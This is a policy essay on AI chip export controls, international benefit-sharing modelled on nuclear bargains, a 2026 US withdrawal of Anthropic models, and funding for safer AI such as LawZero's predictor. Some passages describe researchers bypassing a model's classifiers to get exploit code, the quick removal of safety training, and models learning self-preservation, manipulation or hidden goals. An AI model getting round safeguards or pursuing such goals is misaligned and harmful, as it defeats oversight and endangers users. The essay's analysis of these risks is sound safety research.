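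The difference between training and inference comes partly from the hardware. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly read a model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI assumes that the version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with faster memory costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips have equal memory speed per dollar. A company could therefore sensibly choose Huawei for some of its inference even if it could buy from Nvidia.

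Horinger is weaker evidence of what customers prefer, because Huawei filled its own data centre with its own chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Even if it is true, Meituan might have chosen Nvidia chips if enough had been available.

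Beijing's import limits make it especially hard to infer preferences from H200 sales. Several big internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips, far fewer than their American licences allowed. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Letting companies use most of their H200s abroad would fit this aim, because they would gain compute while Huawei kept its customers in China. The United States would then get little of the dependence it hoped for.

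Beijing's refusal supports the view that China will keep pursuing self-reliance whatever America offers. However, the refusal came after three years of export controls, which may have convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on Nvidia. They might have been less willing to hold back their own AI companies if Washington had never restricted the chips.

### Software that ties developers to Nvidia

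The main reason customers stay with Nvidia is CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

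This supports part of Huang's argument. Developers who use Nvidia chips find faults in CUDA, and Nvidia fixes them and learns what to build next. If those developers move to Huawei, they help improve CANN instead. Sales of Nvidia chips could therefore slow Huawei's software even in a year when Huawei sells every chip it makes. This seems a better argument for sales than the claim that they reduce Huawei's revenue, at least until Huawei can make more chips.

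DeepSeek's work suggests that developers are becoming less tied to Nvidia. Its published code supports both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's chips, so developers who use it can switch between them more easily. DeepSeek made cooperation with Chinese chipmakers a priority in 2026, according to a person close to the company quoted by 凤凰网. It might have done less of this work if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, but it might have wanted a second supplier anyway.

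A chip that is good but not the best also loses its appeal as Chinese chips improve. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) reports that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese company, says its Tiangai 300 chip outperforms the H200 on selected measures. To keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, the United States would have to keep approving newer ones.

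### Separating denial, sales and uncertainty

Denying Nvidia chips to China leaves Chinese companies with less compute and leads some of them to buy from Huawei. Selling the chips gives China more compute, and might reduce Huawei's income and the effort developers put into Huawei's CANN software. But if buyers doubt that the sales will last, they have reason to buy as many Nvidia chips as they can while preparing to manage without them. Short-lived sales can therefore add to China's compute without doing much to discourage its chip industry.

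Chinese buyers have good reason to doubt that they can rely on American chips. The United States allowed the H20, banned it and allowed it again in little more than a year. Within three months, Nvidia went from forecasting no Chinese data-centre revenue to selling $2.4 billion worth of chips and then stopping. Foreign buyers of American enriched uranium had similar doubts after the 1974 closure. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably added to the Chinese buyers' doubts, since buyers have more reason to fear a cutoff when they hear that the seller wants them to be dependent.

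A long-term promise of supply might reassure buyers, but Washington would struggle to make one credible. The Trump administration is divided over foreign chip sales, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), and some members of Congress want the power to review licences for China. Beijing could restrict imports again even if Washington kept its promise.

Sales on the 2026 terms therefore look like a poor way to restrain Huawei. They would add to China's compute almost at once, while Huawei could still sell everything it made. Large, dependable sales might do more to keep developers on CUDA, but nobody has tried them since 2022, and they would reduce the United States' lead much more.

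Better data would help separate these effects. Monthly figures for Huawei's deliveries, prices and waiting times would show whether demand for its chips fell when H200s arrived. Researchers could also compare ByteDance and Tencent, which received H200s in August, with similar companies that were still waiting, and see which moved more training to Ascend chips or assigned more engineers to CANN. Beijing chose who could import the chips, so the comparison would have to account for why it chose those companies.

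The new rule on remote access may help test the effect of denial. If companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad now move to Huawei faster than companies that did not, the loss of access is the likely cause. The effect of uncertainty is harder to measure because it depends on what buyers expect. Their stockpiles, contract lengths and spending on software for a second type of chip would give some indication of those expectations, particularly if that spending continued through a long period of steady supply.

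Much of this information is private. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a system to identify which customers use American chips, because it cannot otherwise know how China is using compute. The November rule will produce some customer records for data centres abroad, but not for those in China, where most of Huawei's customers are.

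## Offering states shared compute and access to AI models

China could respond to American chip controls by expanding its own chip industry, but most countries have no chip industry to expand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries, with almost half of the sites in China or the United States.

Several proposals would have the leaders in AI share some of what they have with other countries, often in return for commitments to safety or restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) divides this "benefit sharing" into sharing resources such as compute and data, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the income from them. If the giver wants restraint, the safe alternative is using someone else's AI, and the offer is meant to stop a state from training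 powerful models of its own without adequate safeguards. But many supporters hope benefit sharing will help poorer countries develop their own AI and depend less on other countries, which requires sharing more of the resources needed to build it.

### What the recipient could keep

The forms of help differ most in what would be left if the supplier withdrew.

| Offer | What passes to the recipient | What it keeps after a cutoff |
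|---|---|---|
| Model access | Use of a model on its owner's servers | Saved answers |
| Hosted compute | Time on chips in the supplier's data centre | Any models it has trained and copied |
| Chips | The hardware and control over its use | The chips, but no newer ones |
| Model weights | A working copy of a model | Everything |
| Joint laboratory | Research methods and experience | What its people have learnt |

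A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a state receives only access to a model, the weights stay on the owner's servers. The state gets what Tech Policy Press calls "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and it learns to use the model but not to train one. The owner can refuse dangerous requests and close an account at once.

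Even access to a model can help a state build its own through distillation, in which a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, thinks DeepSeek and other Chinese companies almost certainly used distillation to close much of the gap with American models. Distillation still takes compute and good engineers, so the risk is greatest when the state given access is already a capable rival.

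Hosted compute is almost as easy to withdraw, but how much the recipient learns depends on the service. Dennis and colleagues distinguish direct use of the chips, which lets engineers try new model designs, from a platform with ready-made tools for building applications. A supplier that wants the recipient to show restraint should prefer the platform, because it teaches the recipient less about designing models.

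A supplier cannot recall chips it has delivered, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that they are hard to stockpile because new generations overtake them so quickly. That is true for a state that wants to keep up with the leaders, but less so for one that wants a particular dangerous ability, because better models and software let old chips do more each year. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of two. Much of the rest probably came from better models and software.

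Handing over a model's weights is irreversible. The recipient can also remove the model's safety training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples.

Scientists learn skills at a joint laboratory, as Indian scientists did at American nuclear centres. Dennis and colleagues cite the IAEA's technical cooperation as a precedent for training AI specialists abroad, but Brown and Kaplow linked the agency's fuel-cycle aid to weapons programmes. However, the people trained may not stay in their country. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reported to be still there in 2022.

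### Bargains modelled on the nuclear treaty

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's idea to AI. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits, especially with poorer members, and use export controls to keep outsiders from developing high-risk systems. The shared benefits would compensate members for following the rules, and the export controls would stop outsiders from gaining by ignoring them. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models.

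O'Keefe recognises the main danger in this plan, that a state might collect compute and weights and then leave. Subsidised model access and reserved capacity for running models would largely avoid the problem. But O'Keefe also wants recipients to lead the design of the offer, and they may well ask for data centres and training at home. Developing countries resisted guaranteed reactor fuel partly because they might have lost the right to make their own by accepting it. China may also offer AI with fewer conditions.

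*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government offer other states monitored access to private cutting-edge models to get them to agree to international rules. Critics in Tech Policy Press expect benefit sharing to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China, which would still own what they shared.

Belfield's version is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that the country met agreed safety standards. Belfield thinks this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or countries friendly to it. Belfield's list of disadvantages includes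 smuggling, resentment of a two-tier system, and a stronger incentive for outsiders to make their own chips.

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies train frontier models together. This would spread the cost of training runs, which might reach $10 billion to $100 billion each within a decade. The project would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners that pay more receive more technology and earlier deliveries. The allies would have some say over the project because it would need Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by companies or a single government, but also harder to achieve than either.

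The F-35 programme also shows how such partnerships can end badly. The United States expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles. Turkey never received its aircraft, but its companies kept what they had learnt from making parts. In 2024 Turkey flew its own fighter, which it had begun planning before the expulsion.

One technical safeguard would be chips that start a large training run only when every partner has approved it cryptographically. A host that seized a shared data centre could not then use its machines for such runs, which would ease the fear Kissinger had about a multinational reprocessing plant in Iran. But O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well such controls would withstand a determined government.

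### What governments and companies have offered

Actual programmes require much less restraint. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote export packages that combine American chips, cloud services, models, security and applications, with federal loans and guarantees to help pay for them. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance on chip supply and manufacturing that India joined in February 2026. Nolan describes the alliance as an attempt to lock allies into American AI infrastructure (*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026).

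The largest projects are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of the capacity. That November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These data centres are more like the proposed black-box enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia than a fuel delivery, because the machines are in the host country but American operators can limit what the host learns.

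The Gulf offers changed behaviour in one respect. G42 sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment around the time that Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. That steered the company away from a rival supplier, but not from building advanced AI. Dennis and colleagues listed the Emirates in 2025 among the countries whose companies were pursuing frontier models. The country was therefore developing its own AI while accepting American compute, and Washington had not asked it to stop.

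AI companies have also made offers to states. In May 2025, OpenAI began a programme that helps governments build data centres at home and adapts ChatGPT to local needs, while partner countries invest in OpenAI's wider infrastructure. Commercial trouble can interrupt such plans without any government order. *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused a British data-centre project, citing energy costs and uncertain regulation. In Kenya, a $1 billion package from Microsoft and G42 included a laboratory that teaches local AI developers to build applications, but not to train frontier models.

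The published terms of these programmes do not require recipients to give up training their own frontier models, so the programmes provide little evidence about whether states will show restraint in exchange for access. Even if a future deal included such a promise, its effect would be hard to judge, because few governments could afford a training run that costs billions of dollars, and the rest would lose nothing by promising not to attempt one.

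### Why AI has no weapons-grade threshold

An agreement on uranium can set limits on enrichment, because inspectors can distinguish fuel enriched to 5% from bomb material enriched to 90%, and everyone agrees which is more dangerous. Hatz and her co-author doubt that a similar bargain would work for AI, because AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material and it is very hard to verify that an advanced system is safe.

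On 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a few partners who defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. These safeguards allow safe uses while blocking dangerous ones, as the Acheson committee hoped in 1946 that denaturing would do for uranium. They work best while the owner holds the model's weights, because a recipient with its own copy could switch the classifiers off.

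Belfield proposes measuring the compute used in training. Governments have often applied extra scrutiny to training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which need data centres too big to hide easily. Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes to an existing model, such as removing its safety training, take almost no compute. A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find out who is training a new frontier model, but it doesn't help much in judging what a recipient might do with a model it already has. Belfield accepts that the threshold would also become much less useful if better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with much less compute.

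Inspection might improve. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its standard model for inspections, and Belfield expects an equivalent for AI to develop gradually. But AI models are changing much faster than reactors did, and a new generation of them could make an inspection method obsolete before governments agree on it.

Hatz and her co-author suggest basing the bargain on AI capabilities instead of hardware, partly because they fear that restricting chips could provoke an arms race. Under "if-then commitments", developers could continue until a test revealed a dangerous ability that the parties had defined in advance, and would then have to take agreed precautions. This approach would suit offers of model access, because the owner can test each model before offering it abroad. However, the parties would have to agree on what a test shows. Anthropic was arguing with the US government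 about this three days after releasing Fable 5.

### The nineteen-day withdrawal

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that to comply, the company had to turn both models off for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

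Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get elsewhere, including from China.

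The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often, and had promised the government expanded early access to future models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that several outlets attributed the reversal partly to worries that foreign rivals would gain ground. Officials did not give that explanation.

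Like the buyers of American enriched uranium before the closure of 1974, foreign customers had done nothing to provoke this cutoff. They also could not easily work out what might cause another. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, the export regulations were a strained legal basis for the order, since the Commerce Department had in May 2025 rescinded a rule that would have covered model weights.

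The uncertainty continued after July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a Center for American Progress piece critical of the administration, describes how OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for releasing frontier models but did not publish it, whereas nuclear fuel banks publish their conditions for releasing fuel. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

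In the make-or-buy model, the order raised q, the perceived chance of a cutoff, for reasons that had little to do with the customers' own ambitions, so it is a fairly clean test of hedging. But L, the loss from a cutoff, was small. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days, and according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), GPT-5.5 had comparable abilities and remained on sale. With the invented numbers used earlier, raising q from 0.3 to 0.8 made the recipient build (10 for buying against 9 for building). If a substitute cuts L from 10 to 3, the recipient still buys even at q = 0.8 (4.4 against 9).

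Cyber defence is the main exception, because a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find. The European Union had already waited about two months longer than the first American organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model.

### Whether Europe hedged

European politicians reacted within days. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, called it another step towards making cutoffs of foreign services normal.

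Most of the spending plans predated the order. On 3 June, nine days before it, the European Commission proposed laws intended to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, as part of a package that aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade. The Commission had not decided how to finance the package. European institutions had also begun replacing some American software before June. Nolan attributes the wider unease partly to American tariffs and to Trump's demand that Denmark surrender Greenland.

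The plan for AI "gigafactories" is older still. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025, for data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and had received 76 expressions of interest by that June. According to AI Frontiers, the EU had scaled its plans down before the American order. The order may have won the plan more support, but it did not prompt the plan. To estimate the order's effect, researchers would need to know what officials expected to build just before 12 June.

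The fund is also small for an attempt at independence. At the exchange rate Nolan uses, €20 billion is about $23 billion, less than a fifth of the $125 billion that AI Frontiers expects Meta to invest in 2026 alone. AI Frontiers suggests using European data centres partly as leverage, because an American company that relied on them would lose something if Washington cut Europe off. This protection would cost less than building rival models and involve less development of dangerous technology. It might not be reliable, though, since the June order was Washington's decision and Anthropic could not prevent it. Iran's share in Eurodif did not guarantee Iran any uranium either.

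Companies seem less eager to hedge than politicians. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 46% of British organisations said that geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36% of all respondents. But 43% said that cost and performance mattered more. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Finnish cloud company UpCloud, told Birchall that his conversations with customers had changed, and not only because of the order. Both companies sell alternatives to the big American cloud providers, so they have a reason to emphasise such worries. Data on how much work customers moved after June would be better evidence.

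Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, advised European businesses to reduce their most critical dependencies on American technology while alternatives mature, rather than abandon it overnight. This resembles a buyer of reactor fuel signing a contract with a second supplier, and it does not require anyone to train a frontier model.

### Open-weight models as rival suppliers

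A second supplier is easier to find in AI than in uranium enrichment, because some companies give their models away. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it. In June 2026, AI Frontiers described open models as only months behind the leading American ones.

A government that fears a cutoff can keep using a model it has downloaded, because the supplier could stop publishing new versions but could not take back the old one. The model will go out of date, but having it lowers L and so weakens the case for building an expensive national model. Large models still need data-centre chips, so a country without them would depend on whoever supplies the compute instead of on the model's owner.

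The option of falling back on open-weight models also weakens any deal that gives states access in return for restraint. A state that breaks its promises only has to switch to a model some months behind, unless the supplier can also withhold chips. Romania used competing nuclear suppliers to escape Soviet conditions, and a state can now do something similar by downloading a model. The United States could respond by promoting American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones, but this would only influence which country's models people use, not what they do with them. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so Khawam (2026) looks for other points of control in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

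Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make matters worse, because users who cannot get a monitored service may turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or models on their own machines, where nobody can see what they do. Gomes expects fewer to do so if they have a "governed alternative", such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. Gomes would prefer to let model weights spread widely and put the controls in the chips that run them. But older chips without such controls would remain in use for years, and O'Keefe's doubts about tampering also apply.

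Some evidence suggests that restrictions push users elsewhere. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, or roughly 7% of the estimated capacity of Huawei's Horinger data centre. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. But those were public tools, and many run on their owners' servers, where the owners can still monitor use. Neither example shows a government choosing an unmonitored model because it could not get a monitored one.

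The argument is stronger for ordinary users than for dangerous ones. A hospital or a tax office would probably accept monitoring in return for a better model and less work. Someone planning a cyberattack might prefer a somewhat older model that nobody monitors. Monitored access could therefore attract most of the world's users and still miss many of the people the monitoring is meant to detect.

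## Offering AI developers safer systems and cheaper compute

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, and they generally care more about winning customers and leading their rivals than about prestige or deterrence. A funder who wants them to take fewer risks can develop a safer kind of AI that meets the same demand. The funder can also make compute cheaper, in the hope that developers will use some of it for safety.

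The first approach is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "differential technological development" in 2002. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, but thought society could influence the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose an engineered virus becomes possible in 2035 and a vaccine against it in 2040. Developing the vaccine three years earlier would cut the period without a vaccine from five years to two.

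Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) and described three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology itself less risky, as a code lock does for a nuclear weapon. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, protect people from it. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk.

The approach depends on forecasting which technologies will be dangerous, which can be hard. Manufacturers first adopted CFCs, for example, as a safe alternative. A substitute also has to displace the dangerous version, and DuPont's customers would not pay for CFC substitutes until governments limited CFCs.

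### An AI that predicts but has no goals

The best-known proposal for a safer substitute in AI comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, warned against the industry's focus on agents, AI systems that plan and act on their own. It proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

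Developers usually train a model to imitate human writing and then reward it for answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both steps can give a model goals that nobody intended. A model may pick up human drives such as self-preservation from the writing it imitates, and it may learn to manipulate people to win their approval.

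The Scientist AI would instead estimate the probability that a statement is true. If a web page contains a claim, the training data would record only that a certain author made it on a certain date. The system would have to explain why the author made the claim, and one possible explanation is that the claim is true. Only direct measurements, computer results and proofs would count as facts.

Training would also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero could not even choose between two versions by checking which made fewer errors in use, because a system can reduce its errors by making its own predictions come true. Separate code would use the predictor to estimate how much an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and would withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

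Bengio and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger consistently across many questions, and very few possible predictors would do that by accident. They show that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the upper limit would be 100%, so the formula would rule out nothing.

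Much therefore depends on C, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be small because training never rewards harmful effects. One objection is that a predictor might still develop hidden goals, perhaps because planning helps it predict. Bengio and colleagues reply that such goals would either show up in the system's required explanations or require a pattern of errors that training penalises. They accept that a system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, which its explanations would not reveal. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the predictor.

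### Why a predictor is only a partial substitute for agents

In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero expects the system to suggest hypotheses in fields such as medicine, climate science and AI safety. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues also wanted it to help researchers build more intelligent AI more safely. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, it will first serve as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's next action could cause harm and blocks that action if the risk is too high.

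These uses leave out much of what companies want from agents, such as finding a fault in a program, repairing it, testing the repair and trying again if the test fails. A predictor could estimate whether a repair would work, but something else would have to propose the repair and carry it out. LawZero would give that work to separate code that people can inspect, and is still researching how to build such agents safely.

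In its first role, the Scientist AI would therefore be used to make agents safer rather than to replace them. It could also become part of a dangerous agent. A developer could write a program that proposes ten actions, uses the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carries it out and repeats. Without the guardrail, this would be an agent with whatever goal the developer chose, and a more accurate predictor would make it more capable. LawZero could refuse such uses while it kept the model on its own servers, but not once someone else had a copy.

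By late 2026, LawZero had a detailed design and a formal argument for its safety, but it did not plan to demonstrate its first working products until 2027. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the training data must achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it. LawZero has also published an experiment on existing language models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, and the models could easily identify the sentence. The result is relevant to whether an AI might notice that it is being trained, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

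In September 2026, the project secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, which will help pay for a Berlin office and dedicated compute in Canada (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). That should be enough to find out whether the design works on a useful scale, though not necessarily whether companies would choose it over a more autonomous system.

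### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

A funder can also leave the design to developers and lower the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that race to develop a risky AI system. Each company decides how much compute to buy and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

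A and B measure how productive a company is at each task, while α and β measure how quickly results improve with more compute. The "safety tax" is how much more a safe system costs than an equally capable unsafe one. It is large when θ is high, because each gain in performance then makes safety much harder to achieve.

A company's chance of winning equals its share of the competitors' total performance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster, but a disaster hurts everyone. Companies therefore have some reason to pay for safety, though less than society would want, because they ignore the harm to their rivals and the public.

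Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company starts with odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster. Compute then becomes cheaper, and the company doubles its spending on both safety and performance.

| θ | Effect on the odds of avoiding disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rise by 19% | Falls from 10% to 8.5% |
| 1 | No change | Stays at 10% |
| 2 | Fall by 29% | Rises from 10% to 13.6% |

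In practice, a company might also change how it divides its compute, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they allow for this. If the companies are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β and less likely when θ is smaller.

Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. It could be low, or even negative, if customers reject unsafe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were very safe. But car buyers have a personal stake in safety because they could be in the crash. A business that uses an AI agent has a similar reason to avoid one that deletes its files, but much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. LawZero's guardrail could be a useful test of demand. If companies with no legal duty to buy it still paid for it and accepted some blocked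 actions, safety would evidently have commercial value to them.

LawZero says its own system has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which would mean θ is zero or less. Even if that is true of a predictor, θ could still be high for the agents that most companies are competing to sell.

### Which developer should get the subsidy

Jensen and colleagues also consider a funder that charges companies different prices. A big enough subsidy to one company makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can make matters worse, because the favoured company may spend most of it on performance while a rival that has fallen behind neglects safety to catch up.

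Subsidising the more careful company is not always the best choice. Jensen and colleagues define a careful company as one that thinks safety is expensive. They find that subsidising it is better than subsidising its rival if the two companies' beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are closer, or if any competitor can cause a disaster, the subsidy may do more good elsewhere.

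They also try defining a careful company as one that expects a disaster to be more damaging. Subsidising the reckless company is then often better. Helping the careful company puts pressure on the reckless one, which responds by spending less on safety. Helping the reckless company gives it a lead that lets it slow down, and the careful company sacrifices less safety to keep up than the reckless one would.

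The best company to subsidize also depends on how productive each one is. When the safety tax is low and any competitor can cause a disaster, helping the less productive company is better, because a wider productivity gap would tempt that company to cut corners. When the safety tax is higher, helping the more productive company is better, because it then faces less competition. If the tax is very high, giving no subsidy can be the safest choice.

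These results come from computer calculations over many combinations of values, not from mathematical proofs. The model assumes that compute is the only input, that companies know each other's abilities and beliefs, that they all choose once and at the same time, and that none can enter or leave the race. The prize is fixed, so a company with a large lead gains little from making its system more capable. A real company might keep improving its system because a better one would earn more, and then even a huge subsidy might not make it safe.

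The funder in the model also can't control how a company uses its compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts that depend on a commitment to safety. These discounts would help only if someone could check that the company kept its commitment.

Giving compute to an organisation outside the race avoids some of these problems. LawZero (2026) reports that Nvidia donated computing resources to it in July 2026. Jensen and colleagues note that their warning about subsidising careful companies does not apply to a developer that cares only about safety. A gift to LawZero should put little pressure on other companies unless they start to see LawZero as a competitor.

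### When safety gains lead to more risk

Even a subsidy that developers spend entirely on safety could increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a risky technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, use a weaker but safer version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. Making the powerful version safer reduces the risk of using it, but also makes a state more willing to use it.

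Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weaker version has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 10% chance. A state will use the powerful version only if its risk is below 6%. If a safety advance cuts that risk from 10% to 5%, the state will switch, and the overall risk will rise from 2% to 5%. If the advance instead cuts it to 1%, the state will still switch, but the overall risk will fall from 2% to 1%.

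The result also depends on how hostile the two sides are. A state that badly wants to beat an enemy might use the powerful version even at a 10% risk of disaster, in which case cutting that risk to 5% would halve the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues find that safety advances are more likely to help when hostility is high, because the states are already taking the larger risk. In their model, hostility itself never makes a disaster less likely.

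Companies face a choice similar to the one states face. A guardrail for agents already on sale would probably reduce risk, since companies are using those agents anyway. But if a company has held back agents as too dangerous, a guardrail might lead it to release them, and would need to be much more effective to leave the public safer.

A safety technique can also advance the technology. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make them follow human intentions. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted. It made the models less likely to give harmful answers but also far more useful, which attracted money and competitors. Bengio and colleagues now count the method among the causes of unintended goals in AI.

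Stafford and colleagues also find that a competitor slightly behind the leader can be more dangerous than one that is level with it. If hostility is high, a capable state that has fallen behind may gamble on an unsafe version because it sees no other way to win, while a state that is very far behind gives up. This fits Jensen and colleagues' finding that a very large subsidy can help where a moderate one does harm.

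### Sharing safety methods with rivals

A developer or government may want to give safety methods to a rival whose recklessness could harm everyone. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when nuclear powers could do this. One of its main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code.

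The United States told the Soviet Union about these locks in the 1960s. The early versions were simple enough for Soviet engineers to develop their own from the general idea, without seeing an American warhead. By the 1990s the locks were more complex and more closely integrated with the weapons, and the United States turned down a Chinese request for help. Ding argues that complex safety technology is harder to share because engineers have to pass on tacit knowledge by working together, which may reveal how the weapons work. Such cooperation needs trust between the two countries' experts, which takes years to build.

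For AI, this suggests starting with methods a rival can use from a written description, such as a test for a dangerous ability, because helping a rival's engineers train a safer model would teach them much more. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also draws on the history of the locks and raises the concern that helping make Chinese AI safer could make it more capable. It suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss risk management and incident reporting.

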